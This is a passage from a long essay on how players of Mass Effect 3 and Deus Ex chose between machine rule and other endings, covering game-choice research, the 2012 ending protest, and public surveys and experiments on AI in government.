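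For *Playing a better me* (2016), Consalvo, Busch and Jong conducted about two dozen interviews with players in 2012. They found that a game's story, length, character design and save system could all push people towards decisions that didn't match their own beliefs. Players also used games to "rehearse their ethos", or try out the kind of person they want to be. Someone who chooses the Control ending might be practising being a responsible guardian. In that case, the choice would reflect their ideal self more than the government they would want. With so few interviews, the study can show that these things happen but not how often.

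Players often choose differently when they replay a game. For *You're Just Gonna Be Nice*, Lange (2014) surveyed 1,067 players recruited through Twitter, Reddit and a games blog. Among those who usually played a game more than once, 63% said they were good the first time and 9% said they were evil. The second time, 49% said they were evil, 35% neutral and 16% good. About 80% of these players always or usually followed their real morality on their first attempt, and they often played again to see what they had missed.

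Lange's respondents were volunteers, and 88% were male. Only 1% said they didn't finish games, so the group was far more dedicated than the general public. But dedicated players are also the ones who replay *Mass Effect*, so BioWare's figures may well mix sincere choices with later experiments.

Lange also found that 82% of respondents put story ahead of rewards such as achievements. This is evidence against the idea that most players who chose Synthesis did so because it was hard to unlock, although people may not notice or admit how much a reward attracts them. Some respondents complained that *Mass Effect* withheld useful dialogue from anyone who mixed Paragon and Renegade decisions. They may have kept to one path so that they would not lose dialogue options, and then carried the habit into the ending.

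A more recent group of studies deliberately changed how choices were presented. In one, *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (Formosa, Ryan and colleagues, 2021), 25 students played *The Great Fire*, a half-hour game about a cinema usher and a murderer. The game labelled each important option "Good" or "Evil". The labels matched most people's intuitions for 12 players and were reversed for the other 13, so that kicking a harmless dog earned them 15 points for goodness. The researchers then interviewed the players and sorted their explanations by theme.

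Moral reasons made up 39% of the coded explanations, emotional reasons 24% and self-interest 11%. Another 17% fell under moral disengagement, which includes saying that it's only a game. The percentages count explanations rather than players, and one person could give several kinds. Some players spared the usher's boss because he was nice, much as Unicorn Lynx sided with Tong. Others wanted a higher score, and one kept choosing good options to get closer to 100.

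Formosa and colleagues also report a larger comparison of 89 players, in which the labels had a statistically significant effect on players' choices. In *The effect of morality meters on ethical decision making in video games* (2023), Ryan, McEwan and colleagues studied when labels have this effect. According to Macquarie University's *Good vs evil*, players mostly ignored the labels when the right answer was obvious, but the labels could sway them when it wasn't.

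In *The Great Fire*, the usher can kill the boss to save three strangers, a decision that resembles Destroy. When 42 students played without labels, they split evenly on it. The endings of *Mass Effect 3* are at least as hard to judge, so the Catalyst's praise for Synthesis could influence players much as a "Good" label would. It might also put them off Synthesis. Some students defied the labels because they resented being told what was right, and players have much better reasons to distrust the Catalyst.

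Players asked about hard choices in games mostly talk about who lives or dies. Wright and Denisova (2024), in *It's a terrible choice to make but also a necessary one*, asked 30 people to describe a morally challenging decision. Twenty mentioned having to kill or spare a character, and 13 mentioned saving or sacrificing one. One respondent recalled having to choose in *Mass Effect* between permitting a genocide and saving whole species. The question was about morality, so the answers don't show that players ignore politics. But when a choice involves both a form of government and the death of a people, as the choice between Destroy and Control does, many players will probably consider the deaths first.

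### An experiment to separate the motives

Existing endings change too many things at once to isolate a preference for machine rule. Control differs from Destroy in who governs, who dies, what happens to Shepard and even the colour of the explosion. A researcher could separate some of these in a short game like *The Great Fire*. Suppose that an AI has helped to end a civil war. The player can join it with a human being and let the pair govern, or dismantle it and hold elections. Players would get one of eight versions at random, which differ in three respects:

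- **The player character's role.** Either the player character merges with the AI, or an official with an equally good record does, and the player character goes home to live under the new government.
- **The casualties.** Dismantling the AI either kills a population of friendly machines or harms nobody.
- **Reversibility.** Either an elected assembly can switch the ruler off at any time, or nobody ever can.

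The player makes the decision in every version, and machine rule leads to the same peaceful final scene. The following results are invented to show how the comparison would work:

| Who merges with the AI | If the player dismantles the AI | Chose AI rule when it was reversible | Chose AI rule when it was permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player character | Friendly machines die | 75% | 65% |
| Player character | Nobody dies | 50% | 40% |
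| Official | Friendly machines die | 60% | 40% |
| Official | Nobody dies | 35% | 15% |

If each version had the same number of players, 47.5% would choose the AI overall, almost the same as the combined share for Control and Synthesis in BioWare's figures. But the share ranges from 75% to 15% across the versions. The lowest figure comes from the version closest to an ordinary political choice, in which the ruler is someone else, the alternative kills no one and the decision is final.

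Averaging over the other differences gives the effect of each change. Support rises by 20 points when the player character can merge, by 25 when the friendly machines are threatened, and by 15 when the rule is reversible. The effect of one change can also depend on another. In this example, making the rule permanent lowers support by 10 points when the player character governs but by 20 when the official does, as would happen if people worried less about being able to remove a ruler they saw as themselves.

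To remove the other influences, the game would also have to offer every option to every player, shuffle the options' order and colours, and record each player's first decision before they can reload. Players should rank the options if there are more than two, and answer a question to check that they understood whether the assembly could really switch the ruler off. Asking them afterwards why they made their choice would help to identify those who were just curious.

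A study would need about 800 players to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect from any one of the three changes. It would need about 3,100 to find out whether permanence matters 10 points more under the official than under the player character.

A half-hour game would probably underestimate how much players trust themselves, because they can't get to know a character in 30 minutes as well as they know Shepard after three games. The developer of a long role-playing game could run a better test by giving different players different terms in the final scene. This would have to happen at release, before anyone had written a guide.

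## What players and critics objected to in Mass Effect 3's ending

In 2012, many players of *Mass Effect 3* were so unhappy with its final choice that they asked BioWare for a different ending. Most of the complaints on record were not about having to share power, or one's body, with a machine, so the protest is weak evidence of how players feel about machine rule.

### The protest

BioWare released Mass Effect 3 on 6 March 2012, and the first reviews were excellent. Aaryn Flynn, BioWare's general manager, recalled in 2016 that about a week later people began admitting to one another that they found the ending weak, and that soon "the whole issue was on fire". By mid-March, players had organised a campaign called Retake Mass Effect, which raised $80,000 for the children's charity Child's Play in less than two weeks.

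One player, who called himself El Spiko, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that BioWare hadn't delivered what it promised. Katherine Cross writes in Uncanny Magazine that the protest also included abuse, harassment and threats.

An official of the Better Business Bureau, a private American organisation that handles complaints about companies, thought BioWare had advertised the game falsely because players could not completely shape the outcome. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority disagreed, ruling in June that the endings were disappointing but different enough that the advertising hadn't seriously misled anyone. Both were comparing the game with its advertising, so neither addressed whether the Catalyst's options were acceptable.

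Casey Hudson, who led the project, defended the ending at first. By 16 March, he and a colleague were assuring players that the team was listening, and he later conceded that players needed more closure. On 5 April, BioWare announced that it would expand the ending for free.

Some people in the industry worried that a studio would give up its artistic integrity if it rewrote its work to satisfy angry customers. The game developer Ken Levine predicted that the protesters would be disappointed with what they got. Stephen Totilo of Kotaku, however, was glad that BioWare was open to revising its work.

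### What the complaints were about

One complaint was that players' earlier decisions made no difference. The website Psychology of Games quotes the journalist Paul Tassi, who wrote that after players had made dozens of important choices across three games, the developers "boxed them into one final choice" that cancelled everything before it. One reader of the site said they would have played the series far less carefully if they had known this.

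Players also complained that the ending lacked closure. Tassi objected that Shepard's crew vanish for the last part of the game and then appear briefly in a cheesy montage. In the original release, their ship crashes on a remote planet, and players learn almost nothing about what happened to anyone else.

Other complaints were about plot contradictions, such as relay explosions that should have killed billions and a Catalyst that ignores the peace between the geth and the quarians. Another Psychology of Games reader felt that BioWare had spent three games teaching players that different species succeed by cooperating and then made an exception for organics and machines.

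The endings also looked alike, with much the same explosion in red, blue or green. According to Missouri S&T's *New Mass Effect game could make or break franchise, researchers say*, players realised after several playthroughs that each choice led to a similar ending. A single playthrough shows only one ending, so this complaint must have come mainly from players who had replayed the game, reloaded a save or watched the other endings online.

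Finally, some people objected to the options themselves. Cross's partner, a science fiction writer, calls the ending "choose-your-colour genocide". Cross complains that Destroy kills EDI and the geth, that Synthesis is imposed without consent, and that Control effectively enslaves the Reapers.

Only this last kind of complaint is relevant to machine rule. The others could apply to a story with no AI in it, and a player could approve of Control as a form of government but still be angry that the game showed so little of it.

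Cross objects to Control because the Reapers would have to serve Shepard, so even her complaint is not about how the galaxy would be governed. Pettit's theory, by contrast, is about the people who would have to live under Shepard's fleet. It is also uncertain whether the Reapers can be slaves, since, as Cross admits, the game doesn't make clear what kind of consciousness they have.

Chris Hepler, one of the game's writers, said in a 2021 interview that the options were deliberately flawed. In his account, Destroy ignores the problem the Reapers were supposed to solve, Control rewards the Reapers, and Synthesis violates everyone's bodily autonomy. The writers didn't want any choice to be right for everybody. Players who found all three repugnant had therefore understood the ending better than BioWare's critics sometimes assume. But Hepler didn't mention the permanent ruler that Control creates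 either. The Siliconera writer who feared what Shepard might become after thousands of years seems to have been unusual.

BioWare had considered endings without any such offer. Drew Karpyshyn, a former lead writer on the series, described one in which the allies lure the Reapers into the mass relays and blow up the whole network. Hepler wanted to propose a weapon that destroyed objects made of heavy elements, including the Reapers and Shepard, but the project's leaders approved the final version before he could. Players would probably still have argued about either ending, but not about whether to trust an AI's terms.

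### What the Extended Cut repaired

The Extended Cut came out for most platforms on 26 June. It dealt with some of the complaints much more fully than others:

| Complaint | What BioWare changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices made no difference | The epilogues vary with past decisions | The story still narrows to a few options |
| There was no closure | New scenes show the fates of friends, species and worlds | Shepard still dies in Control and Synthesis |
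| The plot contradicted itself | The relays are repairable, and the Catalyst explains itself at greater length | Shepard still can't mention the peace with the geth |
| The endings looked alike | Each has its own narration and pictures | The choice still sends a wave of energy across the galaxy |
| The options were wrong | Shepard can object or refuse | The Reapers win if Shepard refuses |

Mike Fahey observed at Kotaku that reactions were mixed. Joe Juba of Game Informer called the additions a "substantial improvement", while Tassi thought they were "too little, far too late". The player who had complained to the Federal Trade Commission was satisfied and considered the ending complete.

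He was satisfied even though BioWare had kept all the options, so he had evidently objected to what was missing from the ending. Longer epilogues could supply that, but they couldn't satisfy someone who thought it monstrous to kill the geth or alter everyone's body.

Fans have since changed the ending more drastically. The Happy Ending Mod by Audemus removes the scene with the Catalyst and leaves Destroy as the only outcome, and Shepard and the other AIs survive it. Its popularity with people who dislike the original ending wouldn't show that they reject machine rule, since almost anyone would prefer a victory without sacrifice to a new form of government.

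### How much of the anger was about the options

Nobody seems to have counted the complaints of each kind. *Is It Too Much to Ask That We're Allowed to Win* (Burgess and Jones, 2017), published in the Bulletin of Science, Technology & Society, is the most relevant academic study. Burgess and Jones used thematic analysis, which means grouping the ideas that recur, to study BioWare forum posts in which players discussed how the ending depicted their player characters.

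Players were attached to the characters and story, and expected to see the consequences of their choices, as they had in the earlier games. They also conflated winning the game with reaching a satisfying ending for its world and characters. In most games the two go together, but in *Mass Effect 3* a player could win every battle and then watch Shepard die.

A player who thinks of winning in this way may see Control as a defeat, however well the new ruler governs. Destroy would come closest to a victory, because a well-prepared Shepard may survive it. This could explain part of Destroy's lead in BioWare's 2021 figures, even if players had no strong feelings about machines.

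Burgess and Jones chose posts that discussed how the ending depicts the player's character. People who write such posts are likely to care about that character, so the themes in them don't indicate how often other players objected to Control or Synthesis themselves.

Players may also have expressed some objections to the offer as complaints about how BioWare wrote Shepard. Burgess and Jones found that some players described Shepard as "acting out of character", which they thought was odd given the players' attachment and needed further research. One possible reason is that the original version gave Shepard very little chance to argue with the Catalyst. A player whose Shepard had defied every villain for three games might say that she would never accept the enemy's terms, which would be an objection to the terms as well as to the writing.

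In UT Austin's *Assuming Direct Control* (2012), a sociologist who had just finished the game reached a similar conclusion about players' expectations. She distinguishes agency, a person's freedom to choose a course, from structure, the laws and norms that limit which courses are open. *Mass Effect* players have agency within BioWare's plot, and for most of the series they can easily forget how much BioWare decided for them. She had imagined an ending with scenes that reflected each player's decisions, large and small. BioWare would still have set the limits, but players with different histories would have seen noticeably different results. Instead, the structure suddenly allowed much less choice.

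She also calls the differences between the final choices inconsequential. Those differences are enormous within the story, so she was evidently judging them by what she saw on screen. If Control and Destroy seemed nearly the same to her, it would be a mistake to read her disappointment as a judgment of either one.

Two Psychology of Games readers would have given up the final choice so that their earlier ones could matter more, and more choice at the end therefore wouldn't necessarily have helped. One suggested that the Shepard the player had created over three games should make the decision. The other wanted good conduct to lead automatically to one ending, bad conduct to a second and mixed conduct to a third. Under such a system, a player might end up with a machine ruler without being asked about it.

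Three comments under the same article attack the ending's morality. One compares the Reapers' excuse for mass murder to the Nazis', another accuses the ending of endorsing racist ideas, and a third complains that genocide becomes the only answer to some differences. None objects to having a machine in charge. A handful of comments can't represent the whole protest, but together with the forum study and the reception of the Extended Cut, they suggest that opposition to machine rule was a small part of the protest.

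The intensity of the anger is a poor measure of how people felt about the options. Psychology of Games explains the anger with the peak-end rule, which comes partly from a study of colonoscopies by the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Patients rated their pain every minute and rated the whole procedure afterwards. The procedure's length had no effect on the overall rating, which depended mostly on the worst moment and the last minute.

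One forum member thought the first 34 hours and 50 minutes of *Mass Effect 3* were great and the last ten minutes dreadful. Suppose such a player rated the last ten minutes 2 out of 10 and everything before them 9. The average over all 35 hours would be 8.97. If the player remembered the game as the average of only its best moment and its last, the score would drop to 5.5.

A reader of the site offers a less mechanical explanation. People had enjoyed the early mysteries partly because they expected them to lead somewhere, so a bad ending made those hours less enjoyable in retrospect. Under either explanation, the final minutes could have made players very angry even if they had no opinion about who should govern the galaxy.

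### Hard choices and happy endings

The ending also had defenders, among them Kenneth Shepard, who argued in 2020 that a crisis as big as a Reaper invasion requires compromises. James Davenport of PC Gamer thought the criticism was out of proportion and distracted people from the rest of the game.

In 2012, Cross considered the ending flawed but misunderstood, and she would have agreed with Kenneth Shepard. She changed her mind after replaying the trilogy in 2020. In her view, *Mass Effect* had always been about achieving ideal outcomes, because its hero can stop wars and save whole civilisations, and nearly every moral decision includes at least one virtuous option. She thinks a game can take this fantasy apart only if its developers build the whole story to do so. She wishes BioWare had accepted that it was making a sincere, pulpy space opera.

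Kenneth Shepard is right that people in a crisis often have only bad options, but the harm a hard choice does should follow from the situation. The Catalyst never explains why a device that can redesign all life can't destroy the Reapers without also destroying the geth. Destroy seems to have this drawback mainly to make the other options competitive.

If Cross is right about the series, its players had also learned to look for the virtuous option, and some may have chosen Synthesis because it seemed closest to that.

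### The mind-control theory

A widely shared fan theory held that the ending takes place inside Shepard's mind. In this reading, the Reapers have been indoctrinating her ever since she touched an alien beacon in the first game that gave her visions. The boy she fails to rescue in *Mass Effect 3*, whose form the Catalyst later takes, exists only in her head. Just before the finale, a Reaper called Harbinger hits her with a beam, and she hallucinates everything that follows. Control and Synthesis are beliefs the Reapers want her to accept, and only Destroy wakes her up.

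Supporters of the indoctrination theory have some evidence. Indoctrination is real in the game, and its two most prominent victims each argued for one of the supposed traps. The Illusive Man wanted to control the Reapers, and Saren wanted to unite organics with machines. The Catalyst also looks, oddly, like a child from Shepard's memories. The game colours Destroy red, which it associates with ruthless conduct, as if to discourage players from choosing the only option that Shepard may survive.

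Hepler denied that BioWare had intended any of this. "We didn't write that," he said in the 2021 interview, adding that the idea had never come up in staff meetings. He agreed that the scene was "trippy", but said this was because Shepard was close to death. He still found the theory interesting and was happy for fans to base stories and modifications on it.

The theory also fits poorly with the game itself. The Catalyst describes Destroy along with the other options, and a Reaper trying to trap Shepard would have no reason to mention the way out. Refusing the offer ought to count as resistance too, but in the Extended Cut it lets the Reapers win. A supporter can reply that Shepard hallucinates the epilogues as well, but then nothing the game showed could count against the theory.

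The theory can influence players who aren't convinced by it. Suppose the galaxy has 20 peoples, including the geth, and all of them matter equally. Destroy is certain to kill one people, the geth, while Control kills none if the offer is honest but dooms all 20 if it is a trap. If the probability of a trap is *p*, the expected loss under Control is 20*p* peoples, which is more than one when *p* is above 5%. On these assumptions, a player who is 90% sure that the Catalyst is telling the truth should still choose Destroy, as long as Destroy isn't also a trap.

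These players judged the offer by who made it. This was reasonable, because Shepard can't test what the Catalyst tells her. A used-car buyer who can't inspect the brakes also has good reason to care whether the seller or an independent mechanic says they work. But distrusting the Catalyst isn't the same as objecting to what it offered. Some of the players who chose Destroy for this reason might have accepted Control if EDI had proposed it and Shepard's own engineers had confirmed how it worked.

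### The sequel that BioWare never finished

BioWare producer Mike Gamble wrote on Twitter in 2015 that "there is no canon ending to Mass Effect 3", meaning no ending that later stories treat as having happened. *Mass Effect fans divided as ME3 canon ending officially confirmed* (Cawley, 2024) quotes this statement, although its headline suggests the opposite. In November 2023, according to GamesRadar+'s *Mass Effect 5 devs says they're thinking hard about canon debates*, Gamble acknowledged fans' debates about canon, including who had really died, but didn't choose an ending.

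No sequel is now coming to settle the question, because Electronic Arts closed BioWare and cancelled the next *Mass Effect* on 21 October 2026 (Ortutay, *Video game developer BioWare shuts down, next 'Mass Effect' canceled*, 2026). The company said a small team had been in the early stages of work on the game, according to Engadget's *EA is shutting down BioWare and cutting around 400 jobs* (2026).

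Former developers have since described how *Mass Effect: Universe* would have handled *Mass Effect 3*'s endings. The novelist Catherynne Valente, who worked on its story, rejected the idea that BioWare could simply make the Destroy ending canon, because some players, herself included, feel strongly about the Synthesis ending. In GamesRadar+'s *Mass Effect Universe would "clean up" Mass Effect 3's endings*, she says the team had found "several" solutions that worked together, but a confidentiality agreement prevents her from explaining them. Romain Toutain, the technical director, said the game took all the players' earlier choices into account and had different timelines, according to GamesRadar+'s *Mass Effect 5 is called Universe*.

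More specific claims come second-hand from a YouTuber, and Kotaku found a source to corroborate them. As *Mass Effect 5 Developer Reveals New Details on Canceled Game* summarises them, the story took place 600 years after the trilogy. After Control, the Reapers would have become "outdated". Synthesis would only have brought people early to a condition that others later reached through ordinary cybernetic implants. The geth would have returned even after Destroy.

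If these reports are accurate, the sequel would have made each ending less permanent or less distinctive. It is unclear what "outdated" means, but if people's technology had overtaken that of the Reapers, people might have resisted a guardian whom nobody could challenge in 2186. The spread of implants would partly support the Catalyst's claim that Synthesis was inevitable, though people could presumably refuse them.

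A television series is still in production at Amazon, and VGC's *Mass Effect merch drops continue for N7 Day* (2026) reports that BioWare's closure hasn't affected it. According to Engadget's *Bioware says next Mass Effect is still in development*, Gamble had written a year earlier that the series' writers had "a lot figured out" about how it fits the canon. The writers could therefore still choose an ending, but viewers would have no say in it.

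## What surveys say about AI in government

Most of the anger at *Mass Effect 3*'s ending had little to do with machine rule, but researchers have asked people directly about giving AI power in their own governments. Support ranges from 4% to 75%, partly because the questions and countries differ so much.

### Better decisions, but not the final say

The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public could have a say over AI, runs a series of online surveys called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, with 1,103 people from 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when the project asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, while 49.7% wanted to decide for themselves after an AI helped them understand the issues.

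Even if everyone in the 3.7% also thought AI would do better than politicians, they would be only a tenth of the people who thought so. The others seem to accept something like Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss. Just 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so their objection wasn't only to machines. Someone who turned Helios down for the same reason would have to turn Everett down too.

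The project also asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans do. Even then, 65.8% said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% that it should never set a criminal sentence. This is close to the choice Denton faces, because participants had to assume the AI was competent and decide only what power it should have. The remaining third didn't necessarily want an AI to make their laws, since some may just have found "never" too strong.

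*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its year, puts the share who think AI could make better decisions than their local representatives much higher, at 58%. This is probably a mix-up, because CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) quotes the project's findings as 58% who trust chatbots more than elected representatives and 37% who expect better decisions from AI. The 37% also fits the other rounds. In the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, agreement rose slightly from round to round during 2025, but the ninth round was no higher than the nearly 38% that Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives for the fourth.

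The participants are not typical of the world's population. The project recruits them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% of those in the ninth round were under 35. More representative polls have found more negative views. *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI*, by English, Posthofen and colleagues for the polling company YouGov, reports what people in several Western countries thought in 2025 about AI's effect on the running of government. The share who thought the effect negative exceeded the share who thought it positive by 27 points in the United States and 20 in Britain. Spaniards were evenly split, and only Danes were slightly positive.

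### Algorithms in parliament

Most headlines about Europeans wanting algorithms to govern them are based on two surveys by IE University in Spain. The university's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports the results of the 2019 survey, which covered eight European countries and concerned important decisions about running the country. The sample was 2,500 adults, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019).

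IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States. It asked how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". In Europe 51% were in favour, as were 75% in China, while 60% of Americans were against.

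IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, overstated this result. The question left some human members in parliament, who could presumably outvote the algorithm. Respondents were also told that the algorithm would serve their interests. A critic of machine rule would doubt that, and the algorithm couldn't do it for everybody at once. Only 16% of Europeans were strongly in favour and another 35% somewhat in favour. The published results show no "don't know" option for this question.

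The two surveys asked different questions in different sets of countries, so they don't show that support for AI rule doubled. In Britain, about a third of respondents were in favour in 2019, which was above the European average. In 2021 the share was almost the same, at 31%, but far below that year's average. The 2021 survey also had only about 250 respondents from each country, so chance alone could move a national result by six points.

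The 2021 respondents were less keen on AI when it would decide their own affairs. IE University found that only about a third of Europeans would rather have an AI than a civil servant decide on their welfare payments, and a quarter preferred AI for their mortgage application. The format may explain some of the gap, since these questions made people choose between a human and a machine. Still, it's odd to trust an algorithm with legislation but not with one's own benefits, and some people may have liked the idea of algorithmic legislators without picturing what they would do.

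### One budget, three ways of deciding it

Experiments can show more clearly what people like or dislike about AI in government, because researchers can give similar people different versions of the same story. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published one in 2020 about how the European Union (EU) divides its annual budget. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel each read a text of about 250 words and saw the same pie chart of the budget. Some read that EU politicians made the decision alone, some that an AI made it alone, and the rest that an AI made proposals which politicians then passed.

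Participants rated what they had read on five-point scales. The table shows how far the two arrangements with AI scored above or below politicians on their own:

| What people rated | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people like them could influence the decision (input legitimacy) | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate (throughput legitimacy) | −0.07, no clear difference | −0.35 |
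| Whether it would achieve the EU's goals (output legitimacy) | −0.08, no clear difference | −0.22 |
| Whether they accepted the decision (output legitimacy) | +0.03, no clear difference | −0.35 |

Politicians alone scored highest on citizens' influence, but averaged only 1.90 out of 5. On the other three measures, they scored about the same as the mixed arrangement. The AI alone scored lowest on all four measures, though its gap with the mixed arrangement on achieving goals was small enough to be due to chance. Starke and Lünich had expected the AI to score higher than the politicians on goals and acceptance.

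The budget was always the same, yet participants rated it lower when a machine had produced it. This suggests that good decisions may not be enough to make people accept Helios. But the participants had no record of good AI budgets to judge by, and they were comparing a system they knew with one they had just read about. They were also better educated than the German population.

A newer experiment, *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), used largely the same measures for a decision about where to build wind turbines. It surveyed 1,205 Germans, with quotas for age, gender and education. In one version a citizens' council preselected the sites, in the other an AI proposed them, and in both a regional authority made the final decision. The citizens' council scored 0.23 points higher on influence, perhaps because citizens were involved rather than because AI was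 not. The experiment found no detectable difference on fairness, goals or acceptance.

Lünich and colleagues also tested whether a crisis makes people more willing to accept AI. Half the participants read a quotation in which Germany's economics minister described energy as a weapon, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The quotation made no detectable difference to how they rated the AI. This result bears only slightly on the argument that Helios should govern because there is a plague to cure. The war was in the news, so participants who hadn't read the quotation also saw the decision as partly about security. The AI was also only suggesting sites for turbines.

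This experiment had no version in which the AI decided alone, so it can't confirm the worst result from the EU study. The experiment's participants also answered in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. People who now use a chatbot every week might answer differently.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) distinguishes trusting a government from feeling in control of it. Participants who read about the benefits of AI in routine government work trusted the government more than those who read about human officials doing the same work, but they felt less in control, whichever area of government they read about. Versions that drew attention to the problems of delegating to AI reduced both trust and the sense of control. Pettit would expect that people could gain trust while losing control, since a power they don't control can still serve them well.

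AI can also make decisions seem more legitimate without making the decisions itself. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviews people about their experiences of a policy issue. Others can then explore these experiences in a display that also shows the predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, even though every participant saw decisions that went against their own preferences. Under JC Denton's plan in *Invisible War*, Helios would hear from everyone, but people wouldn't hear about one another's experiences in this way.

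### A partner who can still say no

The mixed arrangement is the closest these experiments come to a merger, and people rated it about as highly as politicians on most measures. But unlike Denton, who gives up his veto when he merges with Helios, the politicians in the EU experiment remain separate from the AI. They can reject its budget and explain why in public, and voters can remove those they elected.

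A merged ruler is therefore part human, but no separate human can overrule it. If people accept the mixed arrangement because someone in it understands ordinary life, they might accept a merger too, but if they accept it because someone can overrule the AI, they would probably rate a merger more like an AI on its own. Starke and Lünich suspected the second reason, but neither their study nor the wind study varied the power to overrule while keeping everything else the same.

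In the Global Dialogues, at least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decisions because they are the ones affected, whereas an AI isn't affected at all. This is a good objection to Helios governing alone, but it less clearly rules out a merger with Denton, who would presumably still have a stake in the world he governed. Shepard, who loses her body and her connection to humanity under Control, would have much less of one.

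Even when the law gives a human the last word, many people doubt that the human will keep it. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, asked people what they expected if their government used AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 37% were confident that humans would keep oversight and the final decision in critical areas, and 36% were not.

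### Why the answers vary

Diego Rubio, who directed the research centre behind the 2019 IE survey, thought the result was probably related to growing mistrust of governments and politicians. If so, some respondents may have favoured AI mainly to reject their politicians, much as a player might choose Helios just to keep Everett out of power.

But people who distrust government can also be warier of AI. The OECD found that people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about how it would use AI. In the wind study, too, people who trusted politicians less gave lower ratings overall, including when an AI had proposed the sites. This may be because the government was the one using the AI in these questions. People who dislike politicians can like the idea of an algorithm replacing them, but have another reason to worry when politicians are using it.

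Real AI systems also have owners. Zarinah Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reports that 36.9% of participants distrusted AI companies, while 15.5% distrusted AI chatbots. In the games, Helios has broken away from Page and the Catalyst has turned its makers into a Reaper, so players don't have to wonder which company could rewrite the new ruler's instructions.

Support also depends on the kind of decision. A 2024 IE University survey found that 77% of Europeans supported using AI to improve city traffic and 79% were comfortable with it helping people find jobs, but they were more cautious about letting it determine who could receive welfare. Most people agree on the purpose of traffic lights, while setting a welfare rule means deciding who deserves help. High stakes alone don't explain this caution, since 75% also supported AI in police and military operations,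 such as facial recognition, perhaps because they imagined officers using it as a tool.

People may also be more hostile to AI in the abstract than in a particular case. In a general survey cited by Lünich and colleagues, only about 15% of Germans favoured AI in political decisions, yet participants in their own study thought AI-assisted siting was as fair as the alternative. Lünich and colleagues suggest that people judge more pragmatically when considering a specific problem. But the general question could easily bring to mind an AI ruling alone, while the wind study described an AI giving advice, and someone could consistently oppose the first and accept the second.

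### What surveys and games can each find out

The 3.7% of survey respondents who wanted an AI to decide for them are hard to compare with the 17% of *Mass Effect 3* endings in which players took Control, because the alternatives were completely different. The players' other options included killing the geth and altering every living body, whereas respondents could keep the decision and have an AI help them with it. Far more respondents wanted this help than wanted an AI to decide, but neither *Deus Ex* nor *Mass Effect 3* offers it as an ending.

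Surveys can also include people who would never play these games, and record when someone is undecided. For some of the outcomes in the OECD's survey, a quarter of respondents were neutral or didn't know. A player who has reached the Catalyst can't finish the game undecided, and even refusing has consequences. Survey respondents usually consider what it would be like to live under a system, while players decide whether their own character should run it.

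Surveys rarely make people reason through rival arguments. A respondent can support an algorithm in parliament within ten seconds, without asking who would correct its mistakes. By the end of *Deus Ex*, a player has heard Helios, Tong and Everett each make a case and has read documents that undermine all three. The Global Dialogues come closer to that experience than most surveys because participants weigh one another's reasons, but nobody in them argues for machine rule as persistently as Helios does.

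Pollsters could borrow from the games by letting respondents hear the best case for and against an AI government and question both sides, then repeating the original survey question. If support fell once people had considered who could remove an AI ruler, the earlier figure would have measured a first impression. Game telemetry can't show such a change because it records only players' final choices.
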